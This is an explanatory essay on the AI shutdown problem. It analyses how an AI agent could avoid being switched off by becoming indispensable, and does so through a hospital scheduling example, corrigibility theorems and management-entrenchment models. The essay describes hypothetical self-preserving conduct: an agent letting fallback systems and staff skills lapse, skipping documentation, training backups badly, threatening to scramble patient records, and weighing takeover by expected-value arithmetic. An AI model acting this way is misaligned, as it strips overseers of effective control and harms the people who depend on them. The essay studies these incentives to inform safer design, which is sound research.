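# Becoming indispensable as a way for AI agents to avoid shutdown

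## The problem of shutting down an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement between steps. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law deals with halting dangerous machines, Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their access to tools. An agent can run code, open files, use a web browser and call outside services, so it can place an order that a chatbot would only draft.

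People who deploy an AI agent will sometimes want to turn it off, for example because it has a fault, its instructions turn out to be wrong, or someone has built a better one. Most software is easy to turn off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that humans could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what the humans want. If an agent models its own situation and can act in the wider world, whether it shuts down may also depend on its goals. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down when people want it to and does useful work until then.

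Here, as in Thornley's work, words like "want" and "prefer" describe behaviour. Saying that an agent wants something means that it acts as if it wanted it, much as MuZero acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent. The shutdown problem arises whether or not the agent is conscious.

### Utility, expected utility and discounting

Theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because an agent usually can't be sure what an action will lead to, it ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a fair coin toss gives 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails, its expected utility is 5. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose the toss over a guaranteed 4 units, but not over a guaranteed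 6.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences obey four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not show that real AI systems meet these conditions. Developers produce today's systems through extensive automated trial and error, and nobody writes a utility function into them, so describing them as utility maximisers is an idealisation that will fit some agents better than others.

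Goals also differ in how far ahead they reach, called the agent's horizon. Researchers usually express a horizon as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent multiplies a payoff by once for each step until the payoff arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away.

The discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much weight an agent gives to future payoffs, determines how much it loses from a shutdown. If an agent earns 1 unit now and 1 more at every later step, and is never shut down, its total discounted payoff is $1/(1-\gamma)$. That is 2 units when $\gamma$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. An agent shut down right after the first payoff keeps only 1 unit, so it loses 50, 90, or 99 percent of the total, respectively.

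Thornley proves a similar but more general result. Under certain conditions, patient agents will make sacrifices early on to influence whether someone presses a shutdown button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. But patience also helps make an agent useful, since a purchasing system that ignores next month's needs will run out of stock.

### Five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button

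Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong gave the best-known statement of the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, and they study shutdown as a crude form of correction that is simple enough to formalise. They use a shutdown button as a modelling device and did not expect anyone to attach one to a real agent on the strength of their results.

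Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have a first attempt at writing down their own goals, a utility function $U_N$ that may contain mistakes. They also have a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function $U$ that meets five requirements:

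1. If the programmers press the button, $U$ gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. $U$ gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives the agent reason to build further agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The requirement to maximise $U_N$ keeps the problem from being trivial, since a machine that never did anything would satisfy the other requirements. Soares and colleagues included the ban on causing the button to be pressed because an agent that gains from shutdown, and cannot reach its own button, might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. They knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

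Thornley works with a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He wants an agent that is both competent and shutdownable because developers may build useful agents that nobody can shut down if the only shutdownable ones are useless.

### Why an agent would avoid shutdown by default

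An agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even without a survival instinct. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later simplified the argument to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot plays no chess once it is off, so it should try to stay on.

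The standard worry treats survival only as a means to other goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that an agent that has shut down cannot achieve most goals, so staying on helps with a wide range of them. One exception is the goal of turning oneself off, which Omohundro sets aside as irrelevant to most real systems. Philosophers dispute how widely the argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have other goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting human preferences.

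Soares and colleagues proved the basic point for the simplest way of combining their two utility functions. The agent gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. For example, suppose an undisturbed run is worth 10 units, a shutdown is worth nothing, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. If it can cut the chance of a press to one in ten by giving up 1 unit of its ordinary utility, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units by doing so, and it therefore chooses to make a press less likely.

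A bigger reward for shutdown helps, up to a point. With these numbers, the agent no longer gains from prevention once the reward passes 7.75 units. But above 10.25 units, the agent will give up the same 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, if it can. Only a reward between those two figures leaves the agent with no reason to interfere in either direction, and the range narrows as interference takes fewer units. At 0.1 units, it runs from about 9.78 to 10.03. The designers therefore have to match the reward to what the agent expects from carrying on, which changes with the agent's prospects.

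### An off switch that works and goes unused

Soares and colleagues write that a capable agent might avoid shutdown by disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the shutdown button, psychologically manipulating the programmers, or building new agents that have no button. An agent might also avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable, which leaves the button working but makes people reluctant to press it.

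Suppose a group of hospitals hands its scheduling and purchasing to an AI agent. The agent draws up staff rotas, books operating theatres, and orders drugs and supplies. The hospitals' board is the agent's overseer, the person or body with the authority to decide whether it keeps running. The board can shut the agent down. Perez points out that an AI model acts only through conventional software that holds its passwords and accounts, so an operator can halt it by revoking a credential or closing an account. The hospitals' technicians have tried this, and it works.

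At first, the hospitals still employ the rota clerks and buyers who did the work before the agent, and they could take over again. Then some of them retire, and the hospitals do not replace them. The agent rewrites the supply contracts, replacing large standing orders with small deliveries timed to its forecasts. This cuts costs and empties the storerooms. The previous scheduling program stops working because nobody has renewed the licence.

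Some time later, an auditor finds a pattern in the agent's orders that nobody can explain. The board would like to switch the agent off while someone investigates, but learns that hospitals would have to cancel operations and some wards would run short of drugs before anyone could set up manual ordering. So the board postpones the decision, and then postpones it again. The agent has stayed on without tampering with the off switch, lying to anyone or threatening anyone.

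The more humans would lose by switching the agent off now, compared with leaving it running, the better protected it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the same situation in general terms in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and name medicine as one of the fields where it could arise. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often this happens. They also deny that the outcome is inevitable. The hospitals could have kept some experienced clerks and an independent ordering system, and rehearsed the handover.

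Other people would also influence the board's decision. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about why a dangerous system might be hard to unplug, observes that whatever a shutdown would damage is valuable to someone, who therefore has a reason to oppose the shutdown. That could be a surgeon with a full operating list or a finance director who has already spent the savings from using the agent.

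People also leave working switches unused for much simpler reasons. Perez recounts how a man was caught in a station escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though doing so would have had almost no downside for them. The hospital board, by contrast, has noticed the danger and considered the switch, but hesitates because of what would happen after a shutdown.

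That makes the board's position more like that of the operators of an industrial process plant, another of Perez's cases. An abrupt stop there can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut the plant down in sequence. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but Perez finds that such requirements seldom specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the halt. Even if the hospital agent halted cleanly, the wards could fall into disorder.

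Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80 percent of them. Where it could have been stopped but wasn't, either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop it was missing, but the hospital board has both.

This kind of dependence doesn't require any plan on the agent's part. Hospitals depend on mains electricity too, and the grid has no goals. For this reason, *Un-unpluggability* separates how dependence works from whether a system has motives. An agent with goals may still have a motive to increase the dependence, because the calculation that made it worth giving up 1 unit to avoid a press applies to any action that makes a press less likely, which could include letting the old scheduling program lapse.

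In their proof, Soares and colleagues consider a manipulative action that lowers both the agent's ordinary utility and the probability that the shutdown button will be pressed. The action may lower that probability in any way, so the description covers an agent that lets the old program die to make the board less willing to press, even though keeping it alive would have helped the agent do its job slightly better. The description does not cover an action that loses no ordinary utility. For example, small, precisely timed deliveries may be the cheapest way to buy drugs. An agent with no stake in its own survival would then choose them too, and the board would find it just as hard to shut the agent down. The paper acknowledges that its description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. That matters a good deal here because an agent could empty the storeroom to protect itself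 or only to save money.

Forbidding particular tricks may also not be enough. Soares and colleagues warn that if designers add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button, an agent that still gains from avoiding correction has reason to search for methods the penalties do not cover. Becoming indispensable might be such a method, and for most of the process it would look like good service.

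Would agents with long-term goals seek the hospital agent's position, or would they reach it, if at all, only as a side effect of their work? And do the designs that researchers have proposed for keeping agents shutdownable prevent agents from reaching that position, or do they only remove the reason to interfere with the shutdown button?

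## What it means for an agent to be indispensable

A colleague can be indispensable because she is very good at her job, or because nobody else can find anything in her files. Her employer would struggle without her in both cases, but only her skill makes the employer better off, and her filing does harm. An AI agent can be hard to remove for the same two reasons, and we can distinguish them with some arithmetic about the hospitals.

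### Removal cost and fallback value

Suppose the hospitals produce 100 units of value a year before they hand scheduling and purchasing to the agent, and 130 afterward. The agent's usefulness is the 30 units it adds.

The hospitals' loss from switching the agent off now is a separate quantity, because it depends on their fallback value, which is the value they would produce afterwards. This loss, called the removal cost, is the value they produce with the agent running minus their fallback value.

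If the rota clerks and buyers keep their skills, the hospitals produce 120 after the agent is removed. That is more than they produced before it came, because they keep some of its improvements, such as cheaper contracts. Removal then lowers output by 130 − 120 = 10. If the skills and records are gone, the hospitals produce only 60, and removal lowers output by 70, although the agent never added more than 30.

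The 70 splits into two parts:

$$130 - 60 = (130 - 100) + (100 - 60) = 30 + 40$$

The 30 is the agent's usefulness, and the 40 is entrenchment, which is a rise in removal cost caused by a fall in fallback value. When the agent started, the hospitals could have gone straight back to producing 100, so removing it would have lowered their output by 30. Since then, the hospitals have become worse at working without the agent, though it has not improved at its job.

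| Situation | Value with agent | Fallback value | Usefulness | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has just started | 130 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff keep their skills | 130 | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| Skills and records are gone | 130 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Agent improves, staff keep their skills | 150 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Agent deteriorates, skills and records are gone | 90 | 60 | −10 | 30 |

In the last row, the hospitals do worse than they did before they had the agent, but switching it off would still leave them 30 worse off. A high removal cost is therefore poor evidence that an agent does good work.

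Fallback value also depends on how the removal happens. These figures assume that the board switches the agent off today, and they cover the following year. With a year's notice, the hospitals could hire and train new clerks first and would lose much less from the same removal.

### Strategic and by-product entrenchment

Entrenchment is strategic when the agent brings it about because it makes shutdown less likely. By-product entrenchment results from the agent's preferred way of doing the task, whatever the effect on shutdown. The clerks' skills could fade for either reason. The fading is a by-product if the agent would act the same way even if its action had no effect on shutdown.

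*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention with a formal counterfactual test. On its basic definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed to follow from it too. For instance, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, since he would leave the garage alone if the insurer paid him regardless, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since knowing it would be destroyed anyway would give him no reason to spare the garage.

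Now take the hospitals' old scheduling program, with the same numbers as in the shutdown-button example. If the agent lets the program die, it loses 1 of its 10 units but cuts the chance of shutdown from one half to one in ten, so it lets the program die. If the chance of shutdown were one in ten either way, the agent would renew the licence, because renewing would give 0.9 × 10 = 9 units and letting the program die would give 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This is strategic entrenchment, because the agent lets the program die only to make shutdown less likely.

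The small, precisely timed deliveries can instead be by-product entrenchment, even though the agent benefits from the protection. Suppose a run is worth 10 units with small deliveries and 9 with full storerooms, because storage costs money, and that empty storerooms again cut the chance of shutdown from one half to one in ten. On average, the agent then gets 9 units from small deliveries and 4.5 from full storerooms. If the chance of shutdown were one in ten either way, full storerooms would still give only 8.1, so the agent would choose small deliveries even without the extra protection.

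Ward and colleagues refine their definition because agents often act for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. The refined definition therefore allows an agent to intend a group of outcomes together, provided that guaranteeing the whole group would make the alternative just as good and guaranteeing only part of it would not. Under this definition, the agent with the small deliveries intends both the saving and the lower chance of shutdown, because full storerooms would be as good as small deliveries only if they came with both.

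The simpler question is more useful for shutdown. If designers managed to remove the agent's interest in staying on, the agent would renew the licence for the old program, but the storerooms would stay empty.

An outsider can sometimes run this test without knowing the agent's goals. In a behavioural version of the definition, Ward and colleagues fix an outcome in the agent's surroundings and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. For example, the hospital board could commit to keeping the agent for five years whatever happens. If the agent then renewed the licence and began writing manuals for the clerks, its earlier neglect of both would look strategic.

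The same researchers ran into a weakness of this method with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The more likely reason is that the added sentence named the explosive and so revealed what the text was. Applied naively, the method would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A five-year guarantee could likewise change more than the agent's chance of being shut down, for example by making it worthwhile to start staff training that takes three years to produce benefits.

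### Dependence that humans create

People can also lower their own fallback value. In the hospitals, the board chose not to replace the clerks who retired, perhaps only to save their salaries. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. If the board would have left those jobs unfilled with any agent, or with ordinary software, the resulting dependence is neither strategic nor a by-product of the agent's choices.

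People can delegate work without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, options for replacement, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Human choices and the agent's choices will often mix. For example, the board might have stopped hiring clerks because the agent's staffing plan recommended it. We would then apply the counterfactual test to the recommendation, by asking whether the agent would have given the same advice if the number of clerks had no bearing on its own survival. The answer matters to whoever designs the next agent, but the wards face a fallback value of 60 either way.

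### Hard cases

An agent could raise the hospitals' output from 100 to 200 while every clerk stays on and practises the old methods each month. Removing it would lower output by 100, a bigger loss than in any row of the table, and the board would hate to lose it. But the agent isn't entrenched, because the hospitals can always return to their original output. If someone else began to sell an equally good agent, the loss from removing this one would drop to almost nothing.

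Undocumented code is less straightforward. Suppose the agent writes a new ordering system, which raises output from 100 to 130. With documentation, the clerks could run much of the system themselves, and the fallback value would be 120. Without it, they would have to go back to their old methods and produce 100. The fallback value would then be the same as on the day the agent started, but 20 lower than if the agent had documented the system.

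Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different purposes. A board that wants to know whether it has become more dependent over time should compare today's fallback value with an earlier one. To judge the agent's conduct, it makes more sense to compare the agent's action with the alternatives it had, as Ward and colleagues do. By that measure, an agent that could have preserved the staff's skills and records but didn't has lowered the fallback value by 60, from 120 to 60. Missing documentation may not be strategic, though. An agent that earns credit only for orders delivered on time has reason to skip the manual even if nobody could ever switch it off.

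Suppose next that the agent must train its human backups, and it trains them badly. It may be a poor teacher, or it may put its effort into work that counts for more. It would be suspicious if the agent taught new nurses to use the rota system very well but taught the backup buyers badly, even though the lessons were equally hard to give. Unlike the other cases, bad training may go unnoticed. A board that believes its backups are competent will act as though the fallback value were 120, and will learn otherwise only after it has switched the agent off.

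Finally, an agent might threaten to scramble the patient records if the board removes it. The threat lowers the fallback value, so it technically meets the definition, and it is plainly strategic, since scrambling records does nothing for scheduling. But the loss would come from something the agent does, whereas the loss of the clerks' skills hurts the hospitals even if the agent does nothing when it is removed. Technicians can defeat the threat by backing up the records and revoking the agent's access before they announce anything, but those steps would not restore the clerks' skills. It is therefore better to treat such threats as extortion than as cases of people coming to need the agent.

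### Managers who make themselves expensive to replace

The closest formal precedent is a model from corporate finance. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models managers who spend their company's money on assets that are worth more under them than under the next best manager. In one example, a railway's chief executive is the best person available to run it. The company has spare cash that it ought to pay out to shareholders, but the executive spends it on upgrading the railway, because the more the shareholders have invested in the railway, the more they need someone who is good at running railways. The same logic applies to anyone who values their job, including a secretary who designs a filing system that no one else can follow.

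In the model, boards and takeovers discipline managers only partly, so the investment goes ahead before the board understands its effects. The company also can't get its money back by selling the assets. Hiring extra workers doesn't entrench a manager, because a successor can dismiss them, but building a specialised factory might. The manager in the model also owns only a small share of the company and negotiates pay after making the investment.

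An investment of size $I$ costs $p$ per unit and brings in $\alpha B(I)$, where $\alpha$ is the ability of whoever manages it and $B$ rises with $I$ at a diminishing rate. The company is worth

$$V_{\text{inc}} = \alpha_{\text{inc}}B(I) - pI$$

under the incumbent, and

$$V_{\text{alt}} = \alpha_{\text{alt}}B(I) - pI$$

under a less able replacement who inherits the investment and adds nothing to it. The cost $pI$ is the same in both, so the gap between them is $(\alpha_{\text{inc}} - \alpha_{\text{alt}})B(I)$, which grows with every extra unit invested. The manager's pay rises with the gap.

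Shareholders want the manager to stop investing when one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. At that point an extra unit barely reduces the company's value, but it still widens the gap and so raises the manager's pay. The manager therefore keeps investing until the fall in the value of their own shares cancels the gain in pay.

Suppose $B(I) = 20\sqrt{I}$, the incumbent manager has an ability of 1 and the replacement 0.5, and each unit of investment costs 1. The manager owns 10 percent of the shares and is paid 5 percent of the gap between the company's value under the incumbent and its value under the replacement. The best investment for the company is 100, which makes it worth 100 under the incumbent and 0 under the replacement, before anyone is paid. The manager instead chooses to invest about 150, which lowers those values to 94.9 and −27.6. The gap widens to 122.5, so the manager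 is harder to remove. The manager's pay rises by only about 1, while the company loses about 5. Shleifer and Vishny likewise warn that managers may do enormous damage in pursuit of fairly small gains.

Managers can also entrench themselves through relationships. If suppliers and star employees rely on a manager's personal promises, the company loses part of its value when the manager leaves. The film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

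Shleifer and Vishny's evidence fits their model but doesn't prove it. Studies from the 1980s found that managers with small shareholdings resisted takeovers that would have enriched shareholders and made acquisitions that lowered their companies' value. Oil companies spent money on exploration that lost value for shareholders. But managers might do these things because they enjoy running large companies, and Shleifer and Vishny admit that this explanation would be extremely hard to rule out with data. They also accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company, even though they make the manager harder to replace. Most entrenchment in companies may therefore be a by-product, in the sense used for AI agents.

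Later work extended the idea in two ways. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) modelled division heads who entrench themselves so that the company is less likely to sell their division. In *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment*, by contrast, a manager becomes expensive to replace simply by having held the job. After the manager is replaced, the company's results still partly reflect the old manager's work, which makes it harder to reward the new one for good work. It can therefore make sense to keep a manager who has performed poorly.

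### Power as the other party's dependence

Sociologists had separately reached a similar idea. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) defines one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. Dependence grows with how much someone cares about what the other party provides, and shrinks as those things become more available elsewhere, allowing for the money and effort needed to get them. Fallback value measures much the same thing as this availability. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so the same agent could have a great deal of power over hospitals that have dismissed their clerks and very little over a neighbouring hospital group that has kept them.

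Emerson also distinguishes changes that reduce dependence from changes that only make it more comfortable. The hospitals would reduce their dependence by keeping a second ordering system in use, or by cutting back the operations that need precise scheduling. If the board instead decided that unexplained orders were nothing to worry about, it would feel better, but the hospitals would depend on the agent just as much.

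The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a well-known case of indispensability in the state tobacco factories that he began to study in 1956. Rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept their knowledge to themselves, while written repair instructions disappeared from the workshops. They had little formal authority, but the production workers and even the supervisors depended on them. AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* summarises Crozier's general claim that, in an organisation that runs on rules, power goes to whoever controls the remaining uncertainties.

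In the 1970s, Hickson and colleagues developed a related theory that departments gain power by dealing with the problems and uncertainties that matter most to an organisation (Newcastle University, *Strategic Contingencies Theory*). Support for it is mixed. Saunders (1990) surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory (*The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*).

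Crozier described such behaviour as a strategy, but he didn't mean that people plot it. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, explains that the strategy is the analyst's reconstruction of the good reasons behind what people do, and that they are rarely conscious of it. Strategic entrenchment by an AI agent doesn't require a conscious plan either. Training could produce an agent that lets manuals go missing whenever that protects it, without the agent representing this as a plan. The agent would still meet the test for strategic entrenchment, because its behaviour would change if the manuals had no effect on shutdown.

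### What carries over to AI agents

Like a manager, a hospital agent can use someone else's resources to widen the gap between how well things go with it and without it. Irreversibility also matters for both. The hospitals can cancel a bad contract in a month, but may need years to rebuild a team of experienced buyers.

Shleifer and Vishny's manager wants higher pay, whereas an agent draws no salary but could gain more time running. That time is worth something to the agent only if its goals extend far enough into the future and include what happens while it runs. A manager with a large shareholding has less reason to waste the company's money. An agent whose goal is the hospitals' output resembles such a manager, because it bears the full loss when it runs them less well. If its goal also includes their output after its removal, a low fallback value is a further loss to it.

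Switching off an agent also differs from firing an executive, who can take loyal customers along. Shleifer and Vishny use this to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even if firing that executive would have hurt shareholders. A hospital agent that the board switched off can't take suppliers to a rival, so the hospitals may keep more of the agent's contracts than a company keeps after firing an executive.

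One remedy that Shleifer and Vishny discuss is generous severance pay, which makes managers less eager to entrench themselves. A close counterpart in AI is a reward for shutting down. If designers set the reward at the right size, the agent has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

The biggest practical difference between a chief executive and an agent is that engineers can copy the agent. They can run two copies of the hospital agent in the same simulated hospitals, make shutdown depend on the fallback value for only one copy, and compare what happens to the storerooms, the manuals and the clerks. Nobody can rerun a chief executive's career without the threat of dismissal to see whether the railway still gets its upgrade.

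## How a higher removal cost lowers the chance of shutdown

The hospitals' board put off a shutdown because it would have cost too much. A simple model can show how strongly the removal cost affects such a decision, and how much an agent gains when that cost rises. The model derives the agent's prospects from the board's choice. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not estimates for any real system.

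Models of shutdown usually leave out the effect of removal cost. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that they commonly take the chance of shutdown as given, or derive it from near-term interactions between the humans and the AI. Dependence on an AI tends to build up more slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, compares AI systems that run an economy to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs, and warns that shutting down such AI systems will become ever more expensive.

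### The overseer's threshold

Suppose the board learns something new about the agent, as it did from the auditor. Let $U$ be how much better or worse the agent will do than the board had expected. (Here $U$ is a value to humans, not the agent's utility function.) Let $C$ be the removal cost as the board estimated it before the news. Measured against its earlier expectations, the board gets $U$ if it leaves the agent on and $-C$ if it switches the agent off. A rational board therefore presses the button only if

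$$U < -C.$$

If the removal cost is 30, the board will tolerate a fault that costs 20 but remove the agent over one that costs 40. The board's position resembles that of the human in the off-switch game, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes as a stylised model of shutdown incentives in an AI that assists a human.

Suppose $U$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 because the board's expectations are right on average.

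| Removal cost | Chance that the board switches the agent off | Expected value of the board's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01 |

The last column gives $E[\max(U,-C)]$, the average result when the board can pick the better of its two options. Without an off switch, the average would be 0 because good and bad results cancel out, so the column also measures the value of the switch. At a removal cost of 2, the switch still works every time but adds almost nothing to the average. In 48 percent of cases, the board keeps an agent that it would have switched off at a removal cost of 0. The drop in the switch's value is one way to measure the loss of effective control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

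For the hospitals, suppose the standard deviation is 30 units a year. On the day the agent starts, the removal cost is 30 and the board has a 16 percent chance of switching the agent off. If the staff keep their skills, the removal cost falls to 10 and the chance rises to 37 percent. Once the skills and records are gone, the removal cost is 70 and the chance is 1 percent.

That last figure assumes a bell curve, in which very bad news is very rare. If there were also a 2 percent chance each year of a fault that costs 200, the board would remove an agent with that fault whether the removal cost was 70 or 170. Entrenchment therefore protects an agent with moderate faults much better than one with severe faults.

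### What a lower chance of shutdown is worth to the agent

Suppose the agent gets a payoff $r$ at every step while it runs, has a discount factor $\gamma$, and faces a chance $h$ of shutdown at each step. It receives a later payoff only if it is still running by then, so its future is worth

$$r + \gamma(1-h)r + \gamma^2(1-h)^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

The chance of surviving each step, $1-h$, works like a second discount factor. In the hospital example, a removal cost of about 49 gives a 5 percent chance of shutdown, and one of about 70 gives 1 percent. With a payoff of 1 per step, this is what the agent gains from that change:

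| Discount factor | Future at 5% | Future at 1% | Gain | Gain if protection starts 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 0.08 | Less than 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 9.8 |

A lower chance of shutdown triples the value of the future for the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but raises it by only 4 percent for the agent with a discount factor of 0.5. The second agent gains little because most shutdowns happen late, when it heavily discounts the payoffs it would lose. It values a payoff ten steps away at about a thousandth of its size, so it matters little whether its chance of still running by then is 60 or 90 percent. The first agent values the same payoff at nine-tenths of its size.

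An agent's planning horizon matters even more for becoming indispensable than for disabling an off switch. Disabling the switch protects the agent at once, but becoming indispensable takes years, because the clerks who could do its work must first retire and the skills be forgotten. If the protection starts only after 20 steps, the patient agent still gains almost 10 units, while the impatient one gains almost nothing.

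In the model, a patient agent that is already fairly safe may have more reason to entrench itself further than it had at the start, even though each increase in the removal cost lowers the chance of shutdown by less than the one before. Raising the cost from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 standard deviations lowers that chance by 34, 14 and 2 percentage points. But if the board gets fresh news at every step, the same increases add 4, 25 and 57 units to the value of the patient agent's future, because the average time until shutdown rises from 2 steps to 6, then 44, then 741. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the gains shrink from 0.39 to 0.23 to 0.04 units.

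*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when an AI would gain from seizing control. In that model, seizing control always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown, but the AI takes a one-time loss of reward. If the risk is 1 percent per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept a loss of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With a risk of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept a loss of up to 3.74 steps' worth.

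Saklakov also finds that an AI needs a minimum level of patience for a takeover to be worthwhile. With a risk of 1 percent, the discount factor must be above about 0.91 even if the takeover is free, because the AI earns nothing during the step in which it takes over. An agent that becomes indispensable keeps working throughout, so it has no such minimum. If the protection is free, any agent that gives the future some weight gains from it, though an impatient one gains very little.

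A longer horizon may also make the incentive to avoid shutdown more common. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) finds that when an agent gives more weight to future rewards (a higher discount factor), more of the goals compatible with its training would lead it to avoid shutdown. Critics such as Thorstad reject the paper's assumptions about how agents acquire goals.

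### How much an agent would sacrifice

The first theorem in *Corrigibility* concerns an agent that can pay to make a press less likely. Soares and colleagues compare a default action with one that costs the agent $\chi$ in ordinary utility and raises the chance of no press by $\delta$. Let $p$ be the chance of no press after the default action, $v$ the ordinary utility of the costly action if nobody presses, and $c$ the reward for shutting down. Choosing the costly action changes the agent's expected utility by

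$$\delta(v-c) - p\chi.$$

The agent gains $v-c$ in the extra cases where it avoids a press, and loses $\chi$ in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. It therefore prefers the costly action whenever $c$ is below $v - p\chi/\delta$. For the example agent that gives up 1 of its 10 units, this threshold is 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75, the reward above which prevention stopped benefiting the agent.

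The theorem takes $\delta$ as given, and the board's threshold rule supplies its value. Suppose the hospital agent values a run at 10 units and a shutdown at zero. By letting the clerks' skills and records disappear, the agent can raise the removal cost from 10 to 70, which cuts the chance of a press from 37 to 1 percent. It would sacrifice up to 3.6 of its 10 units for that reduction. If the removal cost started at 30, it would sacrifice at most 1.5 units.

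Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility, while Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. In the setting for the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does.

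The proof relies on six conditions, most of which are basic requirements of consistent choice, such as looking at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of a better outcome. The most contestable condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, apart from any effects of trying.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent could take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and if it cares about human preferences, it may not want to defy the request. This is a reasonable reply when an agent is deciding whether to obey. It helps less with entrenchment, because the hospital agent lets the clerks' skills fade years before anyone asks it to shut down, and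 then the board may never ask. Thorstad's reply would apply only if the agent also cared about requests that people would have made if they could have managed without it.

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference about whether somebody presses the button. The Second Theorem suggests that this will be rare in useful agents. It covers agents whose preferences are consistent and complete, meaning that for any two prospects they prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers finding more facts in a run of either length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other pairs it prefers one run, so it usually has a reason to influence the button.

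The Third Theorem is about patient agents making early sacrifices to influence the shutdown button. It requires very little patience. An agent with complete and consistent preferences only needs to be willing, in at least one case, to accept less now to get more later.

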